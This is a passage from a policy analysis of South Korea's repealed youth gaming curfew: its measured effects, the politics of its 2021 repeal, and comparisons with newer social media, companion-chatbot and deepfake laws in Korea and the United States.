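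By the spring of 2015, however, the shares were 99.1 and 88.9 percent. If the policy added about 16 minutes of sleep, a ten-point gap would distort the results by about 1.6 minutes within Gyeonggi. Seoul and Gyeonggi together supply at most about 30 percent of the survey's students, so the national distortion would be less than half a minute. It would also have made the curfew look more effective, yet Choi and colleagues still found no gain in sleep.

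### The claim of a trillion-won loss

Opponents' claims about the curfew's effects need the same scrutiny. *A study on forced shutdown system and trends in legislation* links the curfew to a trillion-won fall in the domestic game market by comparing the market before and after, with no control group, over a period when players were moving to phones.

South Korea had perhaps 4.2 million people aged 10 to 15. If all of them had played and spent 6,794 won a month, the Korea Times analyst's average for players under 14, the total would have been about 340 billion won a year. If the 14- and 15-year-olds had instead spent 25,160 won a month, the average for players of all ages, the total would have been about 650 billion. So even if the curfew had ended all spending by children aged 10 to 15, at every hour of the day, it would have cost the industry less than a trillion won a year.

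Spending data show a similar result. Jo and colleagues compared what individual gamers paid before and after the restriction and found a negligible effect on revenue. They interpreted this to mean that the restriction had not changed players' spending.

This leaves out the companies' compliance costs. The curfew may also have made investors and young developers think worse of the games business, which might have led to fewer games, but only years later. Nobody appears to have measured that effect. The loss could be real, but a fall in total sales is not evidence of it.

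### School bells and cram schools

The curfew's measured effect on sleep looks even smaller beside that of another policy meant to let teenagers sleep more. In June 2014 a student in Gyeonggi proposed on the education office's website that schools start later. The newly elected superintendent accepted the proposal, and most schools in the province moved to a 9 a.m. start that September, about 45 minutes later on average. Schools in Seoul kept their old hours, so Yang and Choi (2020), in *The effect of delaying school start time on adolescents' time use*, could compare the two areas using the same health survey as the curfew studies.

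After the change, average sleep rose from 6.42 to 6.53 hours a night among students in Gyeonggi and fell from 6.26 to 6.11 among students in Seoul. The difference in differences is 0.26 hours, or 15.6 minutes. Adjusting for family, school and year, Yang and Choi estimated a gain of about 16 minutes on weekdays, ten times the largest estimate of the curfew's effect. Students slept about 8 minutes less on weekend days, so the net gain over a week was a little over an hour.

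The researchers had four survey rounds from before the change, and sleep in the two regions had followed the same trend across all four. The same questionnaire detected a 16-minute change in Gyeonggi, so its finding no change after the curfew can't be explained by teenagers being unable to report their own sleep.

The contrast comes mostly from how much each policy could have changed sleep. Nearly every student in Gyeonggi had to get up for school, so a later start could affect almost all of them, and they could gain at most about 45 minutes of sleep. They gained roughly a third of that, getting up 25 minutes later and going to bed 9 minutes later. Opponents were mostly wrong in predicting that students would stay up later and gain nothing. The curfew could affect only those who were playing a covered game after midnight, so even if it had worked perfectly for them, average sleep would have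 barely changed.

With the later bell, students from the best-off families gained 18 minutes of sleep and those from the poorest gained 12.5, because the poorer students put off their bedtime more. They also spent more time on computers and television and studied less. Yang and Choi suspect that closer supervision by better-off parents explains the difference, though their data on this are thin.

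South Korea had also tried closing private cram schools at 10 p.m., which partly answers critics who asked why games should stop at night when lessons went on. According to Yang and Choi, Choi and Choi (2016) found that after the limit, poorer students were more likely than richer ones to sleep longer, and also more likely to spend longer on the internet for fun. Some of the time freed from lessons went to sleep and some to screens, so the results were mixed, as they were for the gaming curfew.

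### China's limits on total time

Supporters of the curfew could argue that South Korea's rules were too lenient. China has been much stricter. From November 2019 it limited players under 18 to 90 minutes a day and three hours on public holidays, and in September 2021 it cut this to an hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and holidays. A cap on total time also stops children from making up the lost hours in the afternoon, as Korean children did.

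China's 2019 limits seem to have made little difference. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues analysed records of more than seven billion hours of play from a company in the industry. After the limits, an individual account was 1.14 times more likely to play heavily in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance to ignore any effect smaller than a doubling, so they treated this as no change. They found the same when they looked at the 2021 rules. But the study counted heavy play across all accounts, so it could have missed a fall among minors if most heavy players were adults, or were children using adults' accounts.

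Studies that looked at minors directly found that China's 2021 limits had a large effect. Using mobile app data, Wang found in *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming* that the limits significantly reduced the use of gaming apps, while use of social media and e-books rose and use of education apps fell. In another paper, based on a nationally representative survey, Wang found that minors' gaming and total time online both fell sharply, which he takes as a sign of high compliance. If so, a government that checks identities strictly and caps total hours can cut children's gaming far more than the Korean law did.

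How much children gained from it is much less clear. The survey paper found no measurable improvement in school results, effort at studying or health, and city-level exam records showed no improvement either. But the newsletter *Screen time, test scores, and state control*, describing a version of Wang's research in the *Journal of Development Economics*, reports that the limits moved time into study and raised test scores. The effect on schooling therefore remains unsettled. China's main game industry association declared in late 2022 that it had "basically resolved" gaming addiction among minors, but The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) noted that teenagers were not studying more.

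The Chinese results make it harder to defend the Korean curfew as a good idea that needed stricter enforcement. Better identity checks would have kept more 14-year-olds out of online games at 1 a.m., and the Korean government could have reported a much larger fall in night-time play. But China's experience gives little reason to assume that those children would have been asleep.

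## Reviewing the law: why it was repealed, and why that took ten years

Most studies of the curfew's effect came out in 2014 or later. By then opinion had started to turn against the curfew, and in September 2014, five months after the Constitutional Court upheld it, the government wanted to soften it. The National Assembly did not vote to abolish it until November 2021.

### Opinion after 2011

Choi and Seo (2014), in *Study on the Perception Changes of Shut down Policy*, ran the same survey in November 2011, 2012 and 2013. They questioned gamers at G-Star, the annual game show in Busan, and non-gamers in Seoul, Busan and other big cities. The 1,187 respondents scored each statement from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

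| Statement | Non-gamers 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | Gamers 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I approve of the curfew | 3.45 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 2.44 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| It solves game addiction | 2.61 | 2.63 | 2.40 | 2.14 | 2.02 | 1.81 |
| It gives young people more sleep | 2.42 | 2.45 | 2.19 | 2.27 | 2.07 | 1.91 |
| It is morally justified | 2.98 | 2.89 | 2.76 | 2.54 | 2.36 | 2.19 |

Gamers disliked the curfew from the start and liked it less each year. Non-gamers went from mild approval to almost exactly neutral, so the paper's abstract overstates this shift when it describes them as having turned against the curfew too.

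Part of the 2013 drop in approval among non-gamers may be due to a younger sample. That year 89 percent of the non-gamers surveyed were in their teens or twenties, up from 43 percent the year before, and younger people had more reason to sympathise with gamers. The fall between 2011 and 2012 is more reliable because it happened even though the sample got older.

Even in 2011, the non-gamers who approved of the curfew didn't expect much from it, scoring it below neutral on addiction and on sleep. Using a survey from the same year, Choi and Min found that non-gamers who thought the curfew was justified also trusted the government more, but found no detectable link between trust and views on whether the curfew would work. This evidence is thin because only 117 non-gamers took part. But if people back a law because they think protecting children is the government's job, a study that finds an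 extra minute and a half of sleep gives them little reason to change their minds.

The Gender Equality Ministry also surveyed young people about their gaming in 2012 and reported that they were playing less. Choi and Seo point out that the ministry simply tallied the answers and ran no statistical test. They also thought that debate about the curfew had died down considerably once it took effect, which was when evidence could have begun to inform the debate.

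### The exemption that never became law

The government wanted to let parents request exemptions from the curfew for their children, but this seems never to have become law. Many accounts nevertheless mention a 2014 reform. TechSpot, for example, reports that parents could request exemptions from September of that year.

Parents probably did not gain the right to exempt their children from the curfew in 2014. The curfew article in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's (KLRI) English text of the Act, as it stood in 2014, has no exception for parents and lets ministers adjust only which games it covers. KLRI lists no amendments between 28 May 2014 and 22 June 2015. In June 2015, *A study on forced shutdown system and trends in legislation* described the curfew as still in force for all under-16s, with people still pressing to amend it. The clearest evidence is that a member of the governing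 party introduced a bill in 2021 to let parents request an exemption. He would hardly have needed to do so if parents had had that right since 2014.

The reason the 2014 plan stalled is less clear. Perhaps neither side wanted it enough, because supporters of the curfew would have seen it as a loophole and opponents may have preferred to wait for abolition. The delay mattered because a parental exemption would have met the strongest constitutional objection to the curfew.

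There was also pressure to expand the curfew, because its defenders could see that children were moving to phones. The government considered extending it to mobile games, according to *Mobile Game Regulation in South Korea* (Sang, Park and Seo, 2016), but that did not happen either.

In November 2017, Kim Byung-kwan, a member of the governing Democratic Party, made the next serious attempt at repeal, but his bill failed. According to Yoon's *Lawmaker urges scrap of 'forced game shutdown law'*, he argued that the curfew ignored games' age ratings, that a uniform ban could not address the different reasons young people overplay, and that it violated the rights of children, parents and game companies. The Culture Minister, Do Jong-hwan, had already said that limits on late-night play should not be compulsory. Yoon noted that the Gender Equality Ministry and parents' groups were likely to resist,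 and they had the Constitutional Court's ruling on their side. Kim had previously headed the game companies NHN and Webzen, which probably made him look less impartial.

### How a children's game became adults-only

In 2021 the curfew itself caused a scandal over *Minecraft*, a building game that some Korean schools used in lessons. The curfew was never meant to keep children from playing it during the day. South Korea's ratings committee recommended the game for players aged 12 and over, according to PocketGamer.biz. Inquirer Technology's *How Minecraft became R-rated game in S. Korea* (2021), a reprint of a Korea Herald report, explains how the game came to be closed to anyone under 19.

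The trouble went back to 2012, when Microsoft responded to the curfew by limiting Xbox Live in Korea to adults. In 2014 Microsoft bought Mojang, the Swedish studio that makes *Minecraft*. It let players of the Java Edition, the original PC version, keep logging in with Mojang accounts. Mojang did not check ages, so Korean children could go on playing.

In December 2020 Microsoft started moving *Minecraft* players to its own accounts, for security reasons. This was a minor nuisance in most countries, but in Korea only adults could open these accounts, a problem Microsoft apparently hadn't noticed. It then ended the grace period for Korean players and posted a notice that they had to be 19 or older to buy or play the Java Edition. A curfew for under-16s between midnight and 6 a.m. had led Microsoft to bar 17-year-olds from the game at all hours.

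The Gender Equality Ministry blamed Microsoft. An official said that any responsible company would adapt its systems to the countries it operates in. The ministry had a point, since the Act did not require companies to bar minors entirely. Other companies had built systems that blocked minors only during the curfew, as the industry analyst Daniel Ahmad noted in comments quoted by GameSpot's *Minecraft Gets A 19+ Age Restriction In South Korea* (2021). But Microsoft had been turning away Korean teenagers since 2012, so the ministry had had nearly nine years to notice this effect of its rule.

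On 2 July 2021, Korean *Minecraft* groups published a joint statement calling for the curfew to be abolished. According to Kang's *Is Minecraft an Adult Game?*, they argued that teenagers used the game to learn design and programming. This was awkward for the presidential office because a year earlier President Moon Jae-in and his wife had celebrated Children's Day with a video filmed inside *Minecraft*, in which they showed children round a virtual version of his offices.

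A petition also opened on the presidential office's website on 2 July. Reports of its size differ mainly because the number was climbing. Inquirer Technology reported over 15,000 signatures on the morning of Sunday 4 July, and GameSpot reported over 67,000 on 6 July. The count was just under 96,000 when Gfinity Esports' *Minecraft Receives Adults-Only Age Rating In South Korea* appeared. Han's *The Spark of 'Shutdown System Abolition' Ignited by Minecraft* gave about 20,000 on 12 July, which must have been out of date. Even the highest figure was less than half of the 200,000 signatures that the presidential office then required for an official answer.

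### From petition to repeal

The repeal process began before the petition, although accounts often suggest that the petition started it. In June, the Gender Equality Ministry chose the curfew as one of its tasks for the "Regulatory Challenge", a reform programme run from the Prime Minister's Office. Han presents this as a response to the *Minecraft* outcry. That may be partly right, since Microsoft had been moving accounts for months, but the petition and the joint statement came later. Two members of the Assembly also introduced bills in June, and by 12 July there were at least five bills.

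| Sponsor | Party | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon Yong-gi | Democratic (governing) | Abolish the curfew |
| Kang Hoon-sik | Democratic | Keep it, but let parents request an exemption |
| Kwon In-sook | Democratic | Abolish it and offer counselling to children and guardians |
| Jung Cheong-rae and others | Democratic | Exempt e-sports players under 16 |
| Heo Eun-ah | People Power (opposition) | Abolish it and replace the word "addiction" with "over-immersion" |

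Kang's bill proposed essentially the same exemption that the government had wanted in 2014. If it had passed, the curfew would have remained as a default that parents could lift.

The Gender Equality Ministry changed its position within weeks. In early July it was still blaming Microsoft. By 12 July an official was telling Han that games, technology and parenting had all changed and that many people agreed that reform was needed. On 30 July, according to Han's *Ministry of Gender Equality and Family "Supporting National Assembly Discussion"*, the ministry agreed to support the Assembly's work on both abolition and parental choice. On 25 August, less than eight weeks after the petition opened, it announced abolition jointly with the Culture and Education ministries.

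Microsoft had meanwhile promised a "longer term solution" (quoted in MakeUseOf, 2021) that would let under-19s back into *Minecraft* later that year. The government could have waited for it and left the law alone. Its decision to go ahead with the repeal suggests that ministers had come to see the curfew as a liability beyond this one game.

### The official reasons and the political ones

According to Bahk, the three ministries gave several reasons. Children now mostly played mobile games, which the curfew did not cover, and used the internet mainly for videos and social media. The ministries no longer thought the curfew was having a positive effect. They added that most advanced countries left the matter to families, and that a state-imposed limit could infringe on children's right to decide for themselves.

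The ministries' reasons for repeal were reasonable, but little in them was new in 2021. Phone games were growing quickly before the curfew began. Researchers had been reporting weak effects since 2013, and the Constitutional Court had heard the arguments about rights before it upheld the curfew. The ministries' reasons therefore explain why repeal was sensible better than why it happened in 2021.

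*Arguments for Individual Choice Gains Traction*, from the Korea Economic Institute (KEI), offers a political explanation. In 2019 the Culture Ministry fought the World Health Organization's decision to classify gaming disorder as a disease, largely by warning that restrictions would hurt an export industry. Other ministries, including Health and Welfare, opposed its position. KEI argues that the Culture Ministry won allies only when the public debate turned from exports to the rights of teenagers and parents.

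The way people talked about the curfew did change, but the argument from rights was ten years old by then. Cultural Action had taken it to court in 2011, and Kim Byung-kwan had put it in his bill in 2017. The more likely change was in who was making it. Kim was a former games executive, so people could dismiss his defense of a child's right to pursue happiness as speaking for the industry. It was much harder to say that about teenagers who had lost a game they used at school.

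There may have been electoral reasons too. Han reported that the dispute had strengthened calls to abolish the Gender Equality Ministry, which gave the ministry a motive to drop an unpopular rule. A presidential election was due in March 2022, and the first teenagers to live under the curfew were now in their twenties and could vote. It is unclear how much any of this influenced ministers. But *The Politics of a 1km-Long Queue... Yeouido Has Learned from Gamers*, an article on the gaming news site Inven Global, describes an Assembly that has since come to worry more about gamers than about parents.

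### Had the law failed, or had its target moved?

The ministries take a generous view of the people who wrote the law, allowing that the curfew may have suited the games of 2011 before children's habits changed. The evidence on sleep doesn't fit this well. The curfew had its best chance of working in 2012, when most young players still preferred online PC games, but the most favourable estimate for that year was a gain of 1.5 minutes of sleep. Inquirer Technology cites a 2019 report by an Assembly committee that put the gain at 90 seconds, probably the same estimate in different units. If the curfew had worked until children moved to phones, the early studies should have found a substantial effect, but they found a tiny one.

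The move to phones made the curfew much harder to repair. In 2012 the government could have tried to save it by making companies check players' identities at login. By 2020, 91 percent of Korean game users played on mobile devices, according to a KOCCA survey cited by Inquirer Technology. A working curfew would have had to cover phones first, and then the video and social media apps that children could turn to instead, which would have made it a night-time ban on most of the internet.

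The repeal is weak evidence of whether the curfew worked, because governments sometimes abandon laws that work and often keep laws that don't. Ministers finally acted because teenagers were being excluded from games in the daytime, a harm that none of the studies of sleep and play had set out to measure.

### Why it took ten years

The Act set no expiry date, so the curfew would stay in force until opponents won a majority to repeal it. A bill such as Kim Byung-kwan's could fail without anyone having to defend the curfew on the record.

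The review that the Act required every two years could not make up for this, because it dealt only with which games the curfew covered. From about 2013, an honest reviewer would have found that children were moving to games outside the curfew, and the obvious remedy was to extend it. But the Gender Equality Minister had to consult the Culture Ministry, which was never likely to welcome a curfew on the fastest-growing part of the industry. Leaving the scope unchanged offended nobody, and in 2021 the curfew still applied only to PC games.

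It also mattered that the reviewer, the Gender Equality Ministry, had proposed the curfew, defended it in court and published the survey suggesting that it worked. Abolishing it meant admitting that a policy closely identified with the ministry had achieved very little. The Culture Ministry was much more willing to say so, but the curfew was in the Gender Equality Ministry's statute.

The 2014 ruling also helped the ministry. The justices had decided only that the Assembly was allowed to impose a curfew, but for years afterwards the curfew's defenders could answer criticism by citing the judgment.

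The curfew probably also lasted because it was so easy to get round. A 14-year-old who played on his mother's account had no particular reason to campaign for repeal, and his mother may not have known there was anything to complain about. Meanwhile, non-gamers thought the government was doing something for children. This changed with *Minecraft*. Mojang accounts had let children get round Microsoft's adults-only rule, and once Microsoft ended that option, many children faced a restriction they couldn't easily avoid, on a game their parents thought was good for them.

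### What remains

The curfew's repeal kept parts of the law's chapter on games. In the current text published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, companies still need a parent's consent before an under-16 can open an account, and the government can now offer counselling and treatment to a young player's family as well as to the player. The Game Time Selection System is the only statutory limit on playing time.

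In 2021, the system operated in 40 games from seven companies, and between 1 and 28 percent of users used it, according to Culture Ministry figures in GamesIndustry.biz's *South Korea plans to abolish gaming curfew*. The upper figure is well above the "negligible" use that Mielewczyk describes. It is unclear whether "users" means all players or only minors, and the wide range suggests that a few games account for most of the use.

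The system has changed little since then. ungovr's tracker, reviewed in July 2026, describes the same right to request limits that the Assembly created in 2011. A larger change may come from a complete rewrite of the *Game Industry Promotion Act*, which the Democratic Party's Cho Seung-lae proposed in September 2025, according to Inven Global's *Full Revision of the Game Industry Promotion Act*. The Assembly had not passed the bill by mid-2026.

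### The same argument about social media

Korean politicians are now considering similar limits on social media. A bill by Cho Jung-hun of the People Power Party would have capped teenagers' daily use. It stalled over doubts about fairness, enforcement and rights, according to IBTimes UK's *Could South Korea Follow Australia and Start Banning Under-16s From Social Media?*. In May 2026 the Family Online Safety Institute wrote in *Social Media Bans An Asian Perspective* that South Korea and its neighbours still preferred to regulate algorithms and design, and that some of them had learned to avoid bans like Australia's.

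Two months later that was less certain. At a policy briefing on 16 July, President Lee Jae Myung called for a discussion of restricting social media for under-16s and held an impromptu vote on it. Kim Jong-cheol, who chairs the Korea Media and Communications Commission, the media regulator, proposed a milder plan that would bar children under 14 from opening accounts and show users from 14 to 19 less of the features that encourage long use. The Korea Times' *Korea's media watchdog floats possible social media ban for children under 14* (2026) reports that he counted about seven related bills in the Assembly and brought up the curfew himself as a reason for care. He promised not to repeat its mistakes, according to Kim Hyun-ah's *Social Media Regulations for Under-16s Take Effect* (2026). Despite that headline, no such limit was in force.

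*Gov't weighs tighter social media restrictions for minors, targeting addictive features* (Jung Da-hyun, 2026) describes the plan in more detail, as it stood by November. Platforms would have to verify users' ages and turn off personalised recommendations and infinite scrolling by default for 14- to 19-year-olds. The commission was also considering letting under-14s open accounts with a parent's consent. It hoped to settle the measures by mid-2027, but there was no date for legislation.

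The regulator seems to have learned from the curfew. Letting parents consent to a younger child's account would be the kind of exemption that the Assembly never added to the curfew. A default setting on a teenager's account restricts much less than a ban, and it works at any time of day. The chairman also said that teenagers should count as people with rights and not merely as subjects of protection, which is close to what Hwang had accused the Constitutional Court of forgetting.

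The plan's weak point is still identity, because everything in it depends on knowing a user's age. Jung notes that minors could use somebody else's account, and Lee Hye-won, the mother of a fourth-grader, predicted the same in Bahk (2026), *Korean parents welcome gov't move to curb minors' social media use*. Park Kyung-sin, a law professor at Korea University, compared the plan to the curfew and argued for treating the young people who are struggling instead of sacrificing everyone's privacy. Kim Jin-sang, head of the state's youth work agency, told Jung Min-ho (2026), in *Social media bans alone won't protect children, Korea's youth agency chief says*, that platform accountability and digital literacy mattered more than blanket bans.

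Supporters have an argument too. Hong Eun-hee, the mother of a middle-school pupil, told Bahk that when parents try to control phone use on their own, "it ends in a fight". The Gender Equality Ministry made nearly the same argument about games in 2011. The law the ministry was defending didn't work, but that doesn't make the argument less true.

Another mother, Park Sun-kyung, asked whether KakaoTalk, the messaging app that most Koreans use, would count as social media, and what would happen when companies released slightly altered services under new names. Hong was already worried about AI character apps, which offer a child personal conversations in a private virtual world. She thought they could be more frightening than Instagram because parents would struggle to pull children out of them.

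## AI laws passed after scandals: how they handle the same choices

Legislatures have begun to regulate the kind of AI product that worried Hong Eun-hee, usually after a death or scandal made the news. California has two laws on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold continuing, personal conversations with a user. A bill in the US Senate would bar minors from using these chatbots. South Korea and the United States have also passed laws against sexual deepfakes, which are fake intimate images of real people, now mostly made with AI tools. The table compares these measures with the curfew. Its last row covers South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law that was not a response to any one scandal.

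| Law or bill | Trigger and time to passage | What it covers | Age check | Who enforces | Review or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curfew (South Korea, 2011) | Suwon arrests, March 2010; 13 months | Online games for under-16s, midnight to 6 a.m. | No method set; companies used ID numbers at sign-up | Police and prosecutors | Two-yearly review of scope; no expiry |
| Deepfake amendment (South Korea, 2024) | Telegram cases, August 2024; one month | Sexual deepfakes, including viewing them | None needed | Police and prosecutors | None |
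| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Texas school case, October 2023; 18 months | Intimate images published without consent, real or AI-made | None needed | Federal prosecutors; Federal Trade Commission for platforms | None |
| SB 243 (California, 2025) | Death of Sewell Setzer III, February 2024; 19 months | Companion chatbots | None; some duties apply if the operator "knows" a user is a minor | Injured users, by suing | Yearly company reports from July 2027; no expiry |
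| Adam's Law, SB 1119 (California, 2026) | Death of Adam Raine, April 2025; 16 months | Companion chatbots used by under-18s | Signal from the user's device, or treat every user as a child | State and local prosecutors; injured families | Audits every two years from 2029; no expiry |
| GUARD Act (US bill) | Both deaths; reported to the full Senate in May 2026 | Ban on AI companions for under-18s | Official ID or another reliable method, for every user | US and state attorneys general | None in the bill as introduced |
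| AI Basic Act (South Korea, 2024) | No single trigger; more than four years | AI in general, with extra duties for "high-impact" systems | None | Science Ministry | No fines until at least January 2027; no expiry |

Most of the AI laws took longer to pass after the events that prompted them than the curfew did. This slightly overstates how long legislators had to respond, because the public may learn of a death long after it happens. Few people outside Sewell Setzer's family knew of his case until his mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, and SB 243 passed eleven months later. The AI laws also didn't follow a long series of failed bills, as the curfew did. State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, and according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), legislators amended it five times before the final votes on 10 and 11 September.

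Only South Korea's deepfake amendment passed quickly. The National Assembly passed it in a month, partly because making such deepfakes for distribution had been a crime since 2020. Members were extending an offence police already knew how to use, so they did not need to set up a regulator or define a new class of product.

### How well the laws fit the cases behind them

Most of the scandals behind the curfew involved people or games that it would not have covered. The AI laws better fit the scandals that prompted them. In October 2023 a classmate of 14-year-old Elliston Berry, in Aledo, Texas, used AI to make nude images of her and other girls and spread them on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to get the company to remove them. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes publishing such images a crime. From May 2026, platforms that host users' content must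 also give people a way to report an image, as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) explains, and must take down the image and any copies within 48 hours.

The Korean scandal was larger. In August 2024 it emerged that users of the messaging app Telegram, mostly teenage students, had been uploading sexual deepfakes of people they knew. *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (Lee, 2025) reports that most of the victims were underage girls. The September amendment extended criminal liability to people who viewed such images, with a sentence of up to three years in prison. It put no duty on Telegram, and it exposed teenagers to prosecution, whereas the curfew had never punished a child for playing.

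The chatbot cases are harder to interpret. Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14 and Adam Raine at 16. Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, says that chatbots encouraged both boys to harm themselves, and their parents have made the same claim in lawsuits. As with games, once nearly all teenagers use chatbots, nearly every teenager who dies by suicide will have used one, so use alone is not evidence of cause. But the conversations survive, and a parent or a court can read what the chatbot wrote. The transcripts cannot prove that either boy would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently, but they can show a fault that the company can fix. The gaming habits of the 15-year-old in Busan could not show that.

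Some of the remedies match that evidence and some do not. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from running a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol to stop it producing suicidal content and to refer users in distress to a crisis service. That addresses the central problem in both cases. SB 243 also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break. This looks like a screen-time rule, and it is hard to see how it would have helped either boy.

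Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, makes a similar complaint about the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in American states. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. She argues that many of the bills simply carry over age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media. She would prefer transparency, better parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and she warns legislators against moral panic. Her argument is strongest against bans and weakest against SB 243's crisis protocol, a targeted safeguard of the kind she recommends.

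### Defining the product

The curfew's definition depended on a technical feature, but California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it does. The term means an AI system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations, whether the user is on a phone or a PC. Adam's Law adopts the same definition.

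A definition like this should stay useful longer than the curfew's, but its limits are less clear. SB 243 excludes simple voice-controlled speakers and bots that companies use only for customer service, technical assistance or productivity. It also excludes video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, which people use for homework and office work as well as companionship. The definition probably covers ChatGPT because people don't use it only for the excluded purposes, but a company with a more specialised product could spend years disputing whether it is covered.

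McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that technology companies are trying to draft state rules that would exempt some of their key products. Korea's exemption for mobile games shows how much such a gap can grow.

Deepfake laws have to choose whether to regulate the tool, the maker, the host or the viewer. The Take It Down Act covers people who publish images and platforms that host them, so its removal duty doesn't apply to a company whose tool only generates images. Minnesota targeted the tools in 2026 by banning "nudification" technology, which alters photographs to undress the people in them. xAI, whose chatbot Grok can alter photographs, sued to block the ban. Although the technology writer Masnick (2026) thinks such apps deserve to be shunned, he called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional.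 A law against tools can prevent an image from being made, but the same software has lawful uses, and people can download image models and run them at home with no company involved, much as Korean children could play offline during the curfew.

### A time limit that parents can lift

Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, most resembles the curfew in limiting hours. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires chatbot companies to set four defaults for every user under 18. The chatbot must not carry memories between conversations, although 16- and 17-year-olds may get limited exceptions. It must not send push notifications. Each session can last at most one hour, and a child can spend at most two hours a day on the company's chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent's account is linked to the child's.

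This is the parental override that the Korean Assembly never added to the curfew. A 17-year-old whose parents are absent or uncooperative is worst off, because nobody can raise the limit.

California also capped total time, as China does for games, instead of closing the service at night. But the cap applies only to chatbots "under the operator's control", so a teenager who has used up two hours with one company's chatbot can move to another's. The text also has no exception for a child who reaches the one-hour mark during a crisis. The company would still have to refer that child to a crisis service, and a good company would presumably keep the conversation open, but one that reads the limit strictly might end it.

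### Checking ages again

SB 243 did not require companies to check users' ages. Its extra protections for minors applied only to "a user that the operator knows is a minor", which gave companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

The GUARD Act goes to the other extreme. As introduced, the bill (U.S. Congress, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026) would have accepted a government-issued identity document or any other commercially reasonable method that reliably distinguished adults from minors. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported after the committee vote that the bill would require age verification for everyone who uses an AI chatbot. That would burden adults much more than Korean game companies did in 2011, because people use chatbots for private questions about health, money and relationships.

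Adam's Law gives chatbot companies two ways to determine a user's age. They can rely on a signal from the user's device under a separate law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the privacy group EPIC. According to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*, parents enter a child's age when they first set up a phone, tablet or laptop, and the device maker tells each app which of four age brackets the user is in. Nobody has to show photo ID. If the signal is missing, the chatbot company must use the age test in California's law on addictive social media feeds.

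The other option is to skip the age check and treat every user as a child. The two-hour limit would then apply to adults too, and the company could not relax it for a user until it had actual knowledge that the user was an adult. This avoids collecting identity documents from the whole population, but adults who would rather not prove their age would get a worse service.

The device signal shares a weakness with the Korean resident registration number, since it identifies whoever set up the device, not the person holding it. A child using a father's old phone or the family laptop will look like an adult. The signal should still work somewhat better than a number a child typed in once at registration, because a teenager who talks to a chatbot in bed is probably using their own phone. How much better depends on how many parents enter the right age, and nobody will know that before 2027.

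### Companies that close the door

Sony and Microsoft turned Korean teenagers away all day in response to a six-hour curfew. Character.AI similarly restricted minors' use of its chatbots before any law required it. In late October 2025, the day after senators introduced the GUARD Act, the company announced that it would stop open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November. It was also facing lawsuits from parents, so the bill was at most part of the reason. The Tech Oversight Project cites the company's restrictions as evidence that the GUARD Act's limits are workable.

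In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064 alongside SB 243. AB 1064 would have stopped companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or engage in sexual conversation (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared that restrictions this broad could end in a total ban on minors' use. He said it was "imperative that adolescents learn how to safely interact with AI systems" (Jenner & Block, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). His worry was reasonable, because no company can promise that a language model will never produce a harmful sentence. Lobbying may also have mattered. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that technology groups had campaigned aggressively on both bills and largely got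 what they wanted.

Adam's Law revives much of AB 1064 in a softer form. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the harmful behaviour, and a single bad output is not automatically a breach. Under the final text, once a company has determined its users' ages, most duties apply only if it lets children in. A company that excludes them must publish how it checks ages, but it avoids the risk assessments, default settings and audits. Penalties are up to 5,000 dollars per affected child for a negligent violation and 15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue for actual harm. A small company with few young users may well exclude them, as Sony did.

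Whether that would be a loss depends on the product. If companies close apps that offer teenagers a simulated girlfriend, many parents will be glad. The GUARD Act rests on the view that minors should not have AI companions, and its supporters do not trust companies to police themselves after what happened with social media. Senator Blumenthal's office quotes the bill's co-sponsor saying, "I'm done with 'trust us.'" *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, reports that the Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, in front of parents whose children had died or harmed themselves.

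The ban risks spreading to general assistants, which would resemble what happened to *Minecraft*. The digital rights group EFF argues that the bill's definition of an AI companion is so ambiguous that cautious companies may block young people from other tools. It also objects that parents cannot consent for their children and that users cannot appeal an incorrect age check, so a 20-year-old mistaken for 17 would lose access.

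Platforms have a similar incentive under the Take It Down Act. They have 48 hours to decide, face a regulator if they wrongly leave an image up, and are legally protected if they remove a lawful one in good faith. The easiest policy is therefore to remove everything that anyone reports. A wrong removal usually does little harm compared with the harm to a real victim, so this seems a better trade-off than shutting a teenager out of a service for years. Still, people could use false reports to get lawful material removed.

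### What anyone will be able to measure

There is little evidence yet about whether any of these laws work. The most concrete numbers are from South Korea, where police received 921 reports of deepfake sex crimes and arrested 474 people between January and October 2024. The September law can't account for most of these figures, although Lee presents them as its result. The Assembly passed it in the last week of September, after at least eight of the ten months had gone by. Publicity and a police crackdown are likelier explanations. Counts of reports are also hard to interpret, because victims who expect the police to act will report more.

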